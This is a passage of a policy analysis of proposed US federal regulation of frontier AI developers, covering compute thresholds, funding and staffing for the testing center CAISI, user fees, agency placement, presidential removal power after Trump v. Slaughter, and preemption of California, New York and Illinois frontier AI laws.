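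Two competing bills are more flexible. The Sanders and Casar bill includes a yearly adjustment, The Standard reports. To keep pace with a threefold yearly improvement, the secretary could cut the 10^25 threshold to about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill starts at 10^26 and allows a different definition if the Energy Secretary proposes one by rule and Congress approves it, according to CongressDocket, a bill-tracking site. Requiring Congress's approval would protect small companies from an overreaching official, but a divided Congress might never vote on a new definition.

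A lower threshold also gives the agency more models to oversee. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations. Fully reviewing each one would be a lot of work for a new agency, but requiring developers to register their models and run a few standard tests would not.

### Other ways to decide who is covered

A law could set its threshold by how much a company spends on AI instead of how much computing it uses to train a model. Spending is easy to audit, and a spending threshold can cover everything a rich company builds, including small models. But it misses a small team that makes a dangerous model cheaply, which will become easier as training costs fall. The FRONTIER Act uses spending only to sort companies that have already crossed its computing threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that spent $15 billion on AI without ever training a model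 above that threshold would have no obligations under the bill. A company that had crossed it once would remain a frontier developer, but its safety framework would have to cover only its models above the threshold.

The bill closes one loophole by counting the computing used for later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications along with the original training run. But the threshold excludes the computing a model uses when it runs, and some models perform much better when a user lets them work longer on a problem.

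Measured capability is the most direct trigger, because a model that can take over a company's network is equally dangerous whether it took 10^24 or 10^27 operations to train. Executive Order 14409 uses this approach for cyber abilities. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it, and a developer who expects heavy duties has a reason to test badly. Capability can also be hard to define. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, describes a banned system as one that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A developer could dispute nearly every part of that definition.

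Congress could combine the triggers. Developers whose models exceed a low computing threshold would have to notify the agency and run a short set of tests, and a worrying result would trigger the heavier duties. The agency should also be able to review a model below the threshold when it has evidence of danger. The European Union's AI Act comes close to this. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", but a company can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less computing as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold.

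### Faster ways to update a standard

An agency can adopt an outside standard by reference instead of writing its own. A federal rule might require developers to follow a NIST testing guide, for example. Under American practice, however, the rule adopts one particular edition, so the agency has to amend the rule when NIST revises the guide. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by requiring frameworks to explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted" practices. What counts as widely accepted will change as the field does, but companies can argue about which practices qualify, and the legal standard will lag if they are slow to adopt a good one.

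Licensed auditors could also update their methods without waiting for a new regulation. Fathom praises the bill for not writing a single testing method into law. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an auditor's license if new technology made its methods obsolete, which gives auditors a strong incentive to keep up.

An agency can put an interim final rule into effect first and take comments afterward. It needs "good cause" to skip the usual notice, but courts read that exception narrowly and have been reluctant to accept a deadline from Congress as good cause. Congress could remove the doubt by expressly authorizing interim rules for the first year or two. Companies would then have to comply with rules that nobody outside government had checked, so the authority should probably expire when the final rules are ready.

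Sunset clauses make Congress return to a law by setting an end date. The June draft of the Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act grew, would have limited its override of state laws to three years unless Congress renewed it. Hawley and Blumenthal's seven-year sunset is long for this field, as the table shows. A short sunset on an entire agency would be risky, though, because one filibuster could block its renewal and close it. Putting the end date on the technical requirements would be safer, because the agency would have to justify or replace them.

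The EU put the technical detail for general-purpose models in a Code of Practice, separate from the law. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The code explains how a company can meet these duties, along with others on transparency and copyright. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must find another way to show that it complies with the Act, while signatories can do so by following the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

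The code's safety chapter is fairly broad. Each signatory writes its own framework, sets its own levels of acceptable risk and uses state-of-the-art tests, so it can adopt better methods without an amendment to the AI Act. A US agency could copy the arrangement if Congress put the duties in a statute and let the agency approve a code as one way to meet them. The agency should not expect to save much time at the start, because drafting the EU code took from September 2024 to July 2025 and finished over two months after the legal deadline. The main advantage comes later, when the code needs revision.

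### Duties that depend on missing tests

None of these methods helps if nobody knows how to measure the danger. The Institute for Security and Technology raises this objection to OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law. OpenAI proposes that Congress build on state laws in California, New York and Illinois, then override state rules on the same risks. Developers would evaluate severe risks, publish their results and hire outside auditors. CAISI would examine the most capable models before release but could not block them.

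The institute argues that these duties are steps that must happen in order, and that the early ones are missing. OpenAI wants companies to assess loss of control and progress toward recursive self-improvement, but there is no agreed way to measure either. Even cyber and biological tests lack a common method, and the blueprint never defines "severe risk". The auditors would need standards and certification that do not exist yet. If Congress overrode state laws immediately and the federal tests took years, the public would have neither in the meantime.

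OpenAI partly anticipates this objection. Its blueprint would make CAISI's evaluations compulsory only once the center had enough expertise and capacity, and would add other responsibilities gradually. The objection is stronger against the override of state laws, which could take effect immediately, and against giving companies too much influence over the measurements. OpenAI would have CAISI develop its measures of self-improvement with developers, among others, and use data that developers supply. If developers define those measures, they largely decide when self-improvement legally counts as dangerous. The institute accepts that CAISI needs developers' expertise but wants published methods, independent validation and a final decision by the public body.

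Congress could require some things before those tests exist. The institute considers published safety reports the easiest to require, because companies already produce them and California's law and the EU code offer templates. It would add a fixed list of contents, a schedule, a place to file the reports and someone to rule on disputed redactions. The regulator would also receive a confidential full copy, so it could see what the company had left out. The FRONTIER Act allows but does not require the Under Secretary to set report formats and redaction standards, and it sets no deadline for doing so. If that work came before the harder rules, the new office could plausibly finish it in 180 days.

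Whistleblower protection is another early candidate, because it can be patterned on other federal laws. The government could also refuse to buy frontier systems that have not had a recognized safety evaluation. It controls its own purchasing, but the institute notes that this would still require agreement on which evaluations to recognize.

For loss of control and self-improvement, a sensible first duty would be for developers to disclose how they measure these risks, keep records of the results and report any change in method. An agency could then compare several companies' methods on the same models before making any of them binding. Without that comparison, it could not tell whether a company that reported little risk had simply chosen an easy test.

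## How much money and which experts would it need?

CAISI gets about $10 million a year from Congress. Estimates of what it needs range from $26 million for basic testing to around $100 million for a full program, and a regulator with legal duties would cost more. A fee on the largest developers could raise $100 million, which is well under 1 percent of what they spend on AI. Hiring may be harder, because federal law limits salaries and many of the best-qualified people have worked for the companies the agency would examine.

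### CAISI's budget

For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million and NIST's AI research at least $55 million, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the government. This brought CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million. But the fund now gives priority to full repayment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*, so it is a poor way to pay for permanent staff.

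The White House asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026), a presentation by NIST officials. The same request would cut the budget for NIST's laboratories from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The House Appropriations Committee would give CAISI up to $15 million, according to its *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report* (2026), but some of that would go to grants for securing AI chips and verifying their location. The committee would also give NIST 180 days to write a security framework for AI systems and guidance on open-source models.

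None of this money has arrived. By 30 November, Congress had not enacted any of its 12 spending bills for 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. Current funding runs out on 11 December, and Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) describes another temporary measure as the most likely outcome. By default, such a measure keeps most funding at existing levels and leaves out new programs (Rosenberg, *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*, 2026). CAISI would then have about $10 million a year without the loan, a third less than in 2026.

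Congress could also authorize more money, though an authorization only permits later spending and doesn't provide the funds. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million, the amount in the draft Great American AI Act. He withdrew an amendment for that sum because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule that prevented the committee from going higher.

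UK AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's yearly appropriation, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Transformer, which includes the loan in CAISI's budget, puts the ratio at almost six and says UK AISI has more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The budget ratio is larger than the staff ratio, so UK AISI can also spend more per employee on computing and outside research.

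The European Commission said in 2025 that the European Union's AI Office had more than 125 staff. The office is harder to compare because many of its staff promote AI research and adoption, and because it also enforces a law. An American regulator would need enforcement staff too, which CAISI and UK AISI do not.

### What each budget would buy

The Institute for Progress, a science and technology policy think tank, estimated the cost of the work that the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to CAISI. Its estimate was $26 million a year for a "limited" center and $84 million for an "equipped" one. The dollar figures in this table are for the equipped center.

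| Work | Yearly cost when equipped | What the limited center could do | What the equipped center would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | Hire some researchers | Work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and run hackathons |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6 million | Write basic tests and baseline standards | Cover all the national-security tests and standards in the plan |
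| Monitor AI and run tests | $13.7 million | Test new American and foreign models for the main risks, such as cyberattacks and weapons | Run more tests more often, and help intelligence agencies and infrastructure operators track threats |
| Share findings and work with industry | $10.2 million | Hold two meetings a year and send a small team to international standards bodies | Add AI incidents to industry standards and help protect models from theft |
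| Management, support, overhead, contracts and computing | About $32 million | Support a smaller staff | Support a larger staff and more testing |

Staff account for most of the cost. The institute starts with $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs. It adds 10 percent for overhead, then 10 percent of the new total for contracts and 8 percent for computing. Each employee therefore costs about $456,000 a year, a figure that can be used to estimate roughly how many people other budgets would fund.

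| Yearly budget | Where the figure comes from | Approximate staff | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2026 appropriation | 22 | $0.7 million |
| $20 million | AI Security and Innovation Act | 44 | $1.4 million |
| $26 million | Limited center | 57 | $1.8 million |
| $28 million | White House request for 2027 | 61 | $1.9 million |
| $84 million | Equipped center | 184 | $5.7 million |
| $100 million | Great American AI Act draft | 219 | $6.8 million |

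These staffing figures are estimates. The institute's single salary figure is too high for administrators and too low for senior scientists, and an agency can also borrow staff from elsewhere in government.

Suppose a 30-day review of one model takes 12 testers, and developers submit 20 models a year. The reviews would keep 20 people busy all year if they were evenly spaced. But if three models arrived in the same month, the agency would need 36 testers at once. A limited center with 57 employees would have to take people off other work, such as building harder tests, while the equipped center could do the reviews and continue that work.

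The computing budget would also be tight. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, running one cyber task 300 times, as described earlier, would cost $150,000. The limited center could afford about 12 such tasks a year and the equipped one about 38. American developers could run their own models for the testers for free, but the agency would have to pay for computers to run Chinese open-weight models.

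The Institute for Progress advocates for more funding as well as estimating how much is needed. It joined Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a group of companies, universities and nonprofits in asking House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. It calculates that CAISI would receive $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as Britain does. That comparison is weak evidence of how much CAISI needs, because testing a model does not cost more in a country with a larger government.

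Even so, $84 million is probably too little for a regulator. The estimate covers a center that tests models and writes voluntary standards, but not the work of licensing private auditors, writing binding rules within 180 days, checking incident reports or defending decisions in court. If that work took 300 public employees, which fits the earlier estimate by Stein and colleagues, they would cost about $137 million a year at the institute's rates.

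### Taxes or fees

Congress can fund the agency through a yearly appropriation, fees on the industry, or both. An appropriation keeps the agency from depending financially on the companies it regulates, but Congress can delay or cut the money. This year's spending dispute could hold down CAISI's budget even though the White House has asked for more.

Some federal agencies get most of their money from fees. The House Appropriations Committee would give the patent office $5.16 billion in 2027, all from fees. Others combine fees with tax money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026) would give the International Trade Administration $590 million, including $12 million from fees. Congress usually still decides how much of the fee money an agency may spend. But an agency with a reserve of fees can keep working when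 other funding stops, as the patent office did during the 2025 shutdown.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to recover nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates. It charges by the hour for reviewing applications and charges an annual fee for each operating reactor. Hourly charges can cost newcomers more because their unfamiliar designs take longer to review. In 2024 Congress ordered a lower hourly rate for companies applying to build advanced reactors.

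The largest AI developers could easily afford a fee. If the agency cost $100 million a year and five companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier split the bill equally, each would pay $20 million. To be in that tier, a company must have spent at least $10 billion on AI and received more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. The fee would therefore be at most 0.6 percent of its average yearly AI spending and 1.2 percent of its average yearly revenue. The hypothetical company described earlier, which spent $15 billion on AI, would pay 0.4 percent of its average yearly AI spending.

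How the agency divides the bill among companies matters more than the total. If it charged the same amount for each of 20 reviews, developers would pay $5 million per review. For a startup that spent $100 million a year on AI, one review would take 5 percent of that spending, a much larger share than its large competitors would pay. Charging per review would also give the agency a financial reason to demand more reviews, and charging by the hour would reward slow work. An annual fee based on a company's AI spending would avoid these problems.

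### Do fees speed up or bias reviews?

Drug regulation offers the best evidence. Since 1992 companies have paid the FDA to review new drugs, and the fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. In return, the agency agreed to targets for how quickly it would decide. GAO found in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) that the median approval time for standard new drugs dropped from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The fees probably explain much of that drop, because they paid for more reviewers.

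Experts disagree about whether the faster reviews were less safe. GAO found little change in the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, which was just over 3 percent in the eight years before the fees and about 3.5 percent in the eight years after. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn or to need serious safety warnings later. FDA staff challenged some of the data. If the pattern is real, the deadlines are a more likely cause than the fees, since reviewers were under the most pressure just before a deadline.

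An AI agency could therefore collect fees without promising faster decisions in return. The FDA negotiates its targets with the drug industry before Congress renews the fees every five years, so the companies that pay help set the terms of their review. With only five AI developers paying, each would provide a fifth of the agency's budget and might have even more influence. Congress could limit that influence by setting the fee in law, making it compulsory and charging the same amount whatever the agency decides. Developers could not switch to a more lenient regulator, as they could switch to a more lenient private auditor.

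GAO also found that drug fees drew resources away from the FDA's other work, partly because the law required the agency to maintain its own spending on drug reviews. An AI agency that depended on review fees might likewise neglect models already in use. A mixed system would reduce that risk. Fees could cover reviews and inspections of American developers, while taxpayers funded the work of developing new tests and examining foreign models.

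The Institute for Progress suggests other sources of money. Congress could create a NIST Foundation to accept money from companies and philanthropies for projects such as fellowships. Donations are riskier than compulsory fees, because a company can stop giving if it dislikes the center's work. The Commerce Department could also shift money within NIST. But raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $84 million this way would take about 10 percent of the laboratory funding in the House committee's bill, and the laboratories already face a cut. Other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI, but the institute does not expect these purchases to support even the limited center.

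### Recruiting against the developers

In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. The institute's $195,200 salary is already the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. Special federal posts for senior scientists and technical specialists paid at most about $226,000 in 2025. Experienced researchers at leading AI companies commonly earn several times that, including shares.

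Matching the companies' pay for a whole agency would be expensive, but a smaller increase for key staff would not. Paying 30 senior testers $500,000 each instead of $195,200 would add about $9 million in salaries, or 11 percent of the equipped center's budget. The legal limit on pay is therefore a bigger obstacle than the cost. Congress has already let the Securities and Exchange Commission and the main banking regulators set their own pay scales, and it could let an AI agency do the same.

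Some experts will accept less money because they value the work. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. Many people consider the center's technical talent among the strongest in Washington, according to Transformer. Unstable leadership makes recruiting harder. The administration removed a new director within days in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The center, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still had no permanent head in November.

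Kratsios proposed "tours of duty", in which experts join the government for a limited time. The Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill, would expand the government's authority to hire AI experts and require audits of temporary fellows, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The government can already borrow people from universities and some nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but that law does not cover employees of for-profit developers. The borrowed experts' employers can keep paying them, which helps the agency get around federal pay limits.

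Short tours are poorly suited to classified work. Staff who run the secret cyber tests under Executive Order 14409 need security clearances, which generally require American citizenship and so exclude many AI researchers. If a clearance took eight months, someone on a two-year tour would spend a third of it without access to the tests. The agency could assign new staff to unclassified work while they wait for clearances and borrow cleared testers from other agencies. It would also need a core of permanent staff, because temporary experts take their knowledge of a developer's systems with them when they leave.

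### Moving between government and industry

Collin Burns, the director removed in April, had been a researcher at Anthropic. Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward that company, so his removal is weak evidence about whether he had a conflict of interest. The agency could hardly exclude everyone who has worked for a developer, since few other people have built or tested frontier models.

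Existing law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, including shares they own. Ethics rules also generally keep new employees off matters involving a former employer for a year. Employees could sell their shares to remove the financial conflict, but that may take time if the company has not gone public. In a small agency, if the only specialist in deceptive behavior came from Anthropic, nobody might be available to test Anthropic's next model for it. A larger agency could hire specialists from several companies and keep each of them off work involving their former employer.

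Fewer restrictions apply when staff leave. Former officials can never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they handled themselves, but they can usually take a job there and advise it behind the scenes. An official who hopes for such a job may be lenient with the company. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

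The opposite can happen too, because an official may attract employers by showing skill. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues found in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015) that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined law firms that defended clients against the commission had generally pursued tougher cases while in government. AI testers might resemble either group. Finding a serious flaw proves a tester's ability to every developer, but judging whether safeguards are adequate leaves more room to favor a particular one.

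Congress could bar staff, for a year or two after they leave, from working for any developer they had tested. Since only a few companies build frontier models, that would rule out most of the obvious jobs and discourage people from joining the agency. The agency could instead pay departing staff during a shorter ban. If 20 testers left each year, giving each of them six months' pay at the top of the ordinary scale would cost about $2 million a year.

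## Where should the agency sit, and what power is left to the states?

Congress could leave the agency in NIST, move it elsewhere in the Commerce Department, give its work to the Energy Department or the NSA, or create a commission or a department for it. Each location offers different expertise, but none would protect the agency from the president, who can probably now remove the leaders of almost any federal regulator at will. Congress can still require the agency to publish its findings and to share reports with state attorneys general, whom the president cannot fire. The bills differ in how much state AI law they would leave in force. The July FRONTIER Act would block the central duties in the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, while Trahan's rewrite would keep any duties stricter than the federal ones.

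### The possible homes

NIST does not regulate anyone, so developers can show its testers an unreleased model without involving an enforcement agency. In a letter to the White House, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, called its experts a "trusted resource" for American AI companies. But CAISI's head ranks far below the people who decide what happens to a model. Seven officials, including two cabinet secretaries and three White House aides, weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, according to a Politico account that Transformer relays. Chris Fall, who led CAISI at the time, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday.

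The draft Great American AI Act would have moved CAISI out of NIST but kept it in Commerce, and the AI Security and Innovation Act calls for a study of such a move. The FRONTIER Act's new Under Secretary for AI Security would outrank CAISI's head. But under the House text, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without a Senate vote and could issue or lift an emergency order against the official's advice. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI, so Commerce could end up with one office that tests models and another that regulates the companies that make them.

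An agency anywhere in Commerce would belong to a department whose main mission is economic growth. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have therefore considered the departments of Energy, War or State. State has expertise in diplomacy, and War has expertise in military uses of AI. Energy, which Hawley and Blumenthal chose for their testing program, has national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. That agreement could create a conflict of interest too, because the department would be regulating its partners. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its regulatory role to a separate body.

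The Gottheimer and Lawler bill would have the NSA run the reviews. Few organizations know more about breaking into networks, but the NSA knows much less about pathogens. It also collects foreign intelligence, sometimes by exploiting software flaws unknown to the public, so it may have reasons to keep a model's discoveries secret.

A commission would have several members, often from both parties, who decide by vote. That makes sudden policy changes less likely but slows decisions. A new department, as in the Sanders and Casar bill, would give AI safety a cabinet seat and a staff with no other mission, but it would take time to build. The Department of Homeland Security was able to open within months of the 2002 law that created it because it absorbed 22 existing federal bodies. An AI department would have little to absorb beyond CAISI, and under the bill development would stay paused while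 the department hired.

### Relying on existing agencies

The White House told Congress in March that it prefers to leave AI to existing agencies. This works well for many uses of AI. The FDA understands medical devices, bank examiners understand lending, and both can already act against a product that breaks their rules. A new agency that duplicated their work would give a hospital or a bank two regulators for the same software.

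The approach works less well for a general-purpose model before release. The hypothetical model described earlier, which could break into one hospital network in five, is not a medical device, and no existing agency has a clear duty to test it. In June the government had to use export controls, which Congress did not design for this purpose. Bullock argues that technical and regulatory expertise takes years to build, so the government should start building it before an emergency. Existing agencies could keep their powers over AI products while a specialist body tested the underlying models and shared the results.

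UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it helps British regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer notes that the reports OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. UK AISI's larger budget may explain much of the difference, but its connections help its findings reach people who can act on them.

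The Super Intelligence Force that Trump created in October could provide some of this coordination. Its head, Jay Clayton, already oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so he is well placed to settle disputes like the one over Mythos. But without a statute, the force has no powers over developers beyond those its member agencies already hold, and a president could dissolve it as easily as Trump created it. Its goal of keeping America ahead also gives it the same mixed motives as Commerce. The administration's plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House would bring technical advice closer to the president but weaken the testing center.

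### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI has little protection from the White House, as the events of June show. On 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the center over national-security concerns. The administration had told it to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

In his letter of 26 June, Budd asked Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, to let CAISI continue its work and publish as much of it as possible. He argued that public findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's new role but wanted it to work with CAISI.

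Some secrecy is reasonable because a full account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker do the same. But CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compared scores, and an agency can black out dangerous details without withholding the whole report.

CAISI was publishing again within four weeks of Budd's letter, when it and UK AISI released their joint assessment of Kimi K3. The timing does not prove that the letter prompted the release. Because Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, the assessment also does not show whether CAISI is free to publish an unwelcome finding about an American one.

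Moving CAISI would not have prevented the halt. The president directs the secretaries of Commerce and Energy and the NSA's leadership, and could have told any of them to keep the results private. The order probably broke no law, because no statute requires CAISI to publish anything.

### What the Supreme Court allows

Until this year Congress could protect an agency more strongly by forbidding the president to fire its leaders without good reason. Five commissioners run the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. Each serves seven years, and under the statute the president could remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

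Slaughter sued, but in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the restriction violated the Constitution. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so he must be able to remove the people who use it on his behalf. Voters can then hold him responsible for what they do. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected the FTC's commissioners.

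The Court said that the FTC exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court. An AI commission that wrote rules for developers and sued those that broke them would do much the same, so Congress probably cannot protect the commission's members from dismissal. On the same day, the Court upheld such protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, but it cited that institution's distinct history, and an AI agency would have no comparable history.

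A body that only tests models and publishes the results might still qualify for protection, because the majority left room for offices that exercise no executive power. It did not define the limits of that power. Congress could put testing in a protected body and give the power to issue orders to a separate regulator, as it has done in aviation. But if the testing body could compel a company to hand over its weights, a court might well decide that it was exercising executive power.

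Congress could avoid that dispute by placing the testers in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot remove. But such a body could not enforce the law, so another agency would have to make developers cooperate.

The FRONTIER Act gives its Under Secretary no protection from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court left open whether a president can directly fire officials whom a department head appoints. That uncertainty would give the Under Secretary little protection, because the president could tell the Commerce Secretary to fire the official or could replace the Secretary. The ruling also raises doubts about job protection for ordinary civil servants, including a tester who reports that a favored company's model is dangerous.

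### Safeguards that survive the ruling

Congress still decides what an agency must do and how. It could require a Senate vote on the agency's head, so that senators could reject someone unqualified or too close to a developer. If it created a commission, it could require a minimum number of members, or a large majority of them, to approve major decisions. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may slow an agency down or stop it. From January 2017 until March 2022, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had too few members to decide cases and was left with a backlog of more than 3,000.

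The effect on an AI agency would depend on what happens when the agency doesn't make a decision. If a commission reviewed models under a deadline like the one in the Gottheimer and Lawler bill, a president could let every model through by firing so many members that the commission couldn't vote.

Congress could require the agency to publish each finished model evaluation within 30 days, with dangerous details removed, and to send the full version to the relevant committees. An official who wanted to suppress a report would then have to break the law or persuade Congress to change it. An administration could still cancel a test before it produced a result, so Congress would also need to specify which models the agency must test.

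The FRONTIER Act would impose some duties of this kind. The Secretary would have to publish final emergency orders, send Congress a copy of every emergency order within three days, and report on the use of this power twice a year. From 2028, the Under Secretary would report to Congress every year on safety incidents, with the companies' names removed. But the bill would exempt audit reports held by officials from public-records requests. It also requires no government tests, so there would be no government test results to publish.

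A fixed budget helps protect an agency from an administration or Congress that would underfund it, but the agency's leaders still have to spend the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote in Congress, and in February 2025 its acting head, whom Trump had chosen, declined to request the next payment. A law could make an AI agency's payments automatic and set a minimum level of testing.

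### Three ways to override state law

Congress can override state laws by passing a statute, which is called preemption, but the president cannot do this alone. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, therefore puts pressure on states instead. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

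In July the FTC sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, disputes the commission's authority to do this. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but the state replaced the law in May before any court ruled.

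Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315, which requires outside audits, this year. All three laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* sets out the differences. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, while the other two states can fine them up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file ownership information.

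Congress has seen three proposals for dealing with these laws. The June draft would have blocked for three years any state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Section 9 of the July FRONTIER Act has no end date but covers only disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's November summary would turn the federal rules into a floor, so they would override only weaker state laws. The last column of this table compares the state laws with the duties in the July bill, because Trahan has not released her new text.

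| State law | June draft, three-year freeze | July bill, Section 9 | November rewrite, federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Blocks rules on testing and frameworks; incident reports on released models might survive | Blocks frameworks, model reports and incident reports; whistleblower rules probably survive | The 15-day reporting deadline gives way to 72 hours; stricter duties stand |
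| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Blocks the same duties and probably the ownership filings | The 72-hour deadline matches the federal one; higher repeat fines might stand |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California, and probably blocks audits | Blocks the same duties as in New York, and audits | Audits stand where they are stricter than the federal ones |

The June draft would have reached well beyond these three laws. Its definition of development included training a model and deciding whether it is safe to release. Bullock expects courts would have looked at a state law's practical effect, as the Supreme Court did when it struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated. A state rule about chatbots for children might have been overridden if a company could comply only by retraining its model. According to ArcaMax,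 Trahan's office said the draft would also have overridden AB 2013, the California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

Section 9 is much narrower. It leaves states free to regulate companies that use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws such as those against fraud. It blocks "new substantive obligations", but California could argue that the duties in a 2025 law are not new. The sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names all three state laws as targets, but judges give a summary less weight than the statute's text.

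The bill would bar states from requiring any AI developer to report safety incidents to them, whatever the size of its models, but the federal reporting duty applies only to companies that have crossed the bill's computing threshold. A company that has trained only smaller models might therefore not have to report a loss of control to anyone. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold, the federal duty would cover fewer companies.

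The timing creates another gap. Section 9 would take effect the day the bill became law, but Commerce would have 180 days to set up the federal system for reporting incidents, and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. Congress could close this gap by letting each state duty continue until the matching federal one begins.

A floor would avoid both gaps, but someone would have to decide which law is stricter. Suppose a developer in New York breaks a rule for the second time and takes 30 days to fix the problem. At $1 million a day, the federal fine could reach $30 million, while New York's limit would be $3 million if a court treated the episode as one violation. But if the developer committed three repeat violations in one day, New York could fine it $9 million and the federal government only $3 million. The new bill would need to specify whether courts should compare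 whole laws or individual duties, and perhaps let both sets of penalties apply.

### One national rule or many

Supporters of a single national rule say that companies cannot sensibly follow 50 different sets of requirements. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backs the Obernolte and Trahan bill, warned of "falling behind China" in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. According to Broadband Breakfast, the group estimates that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

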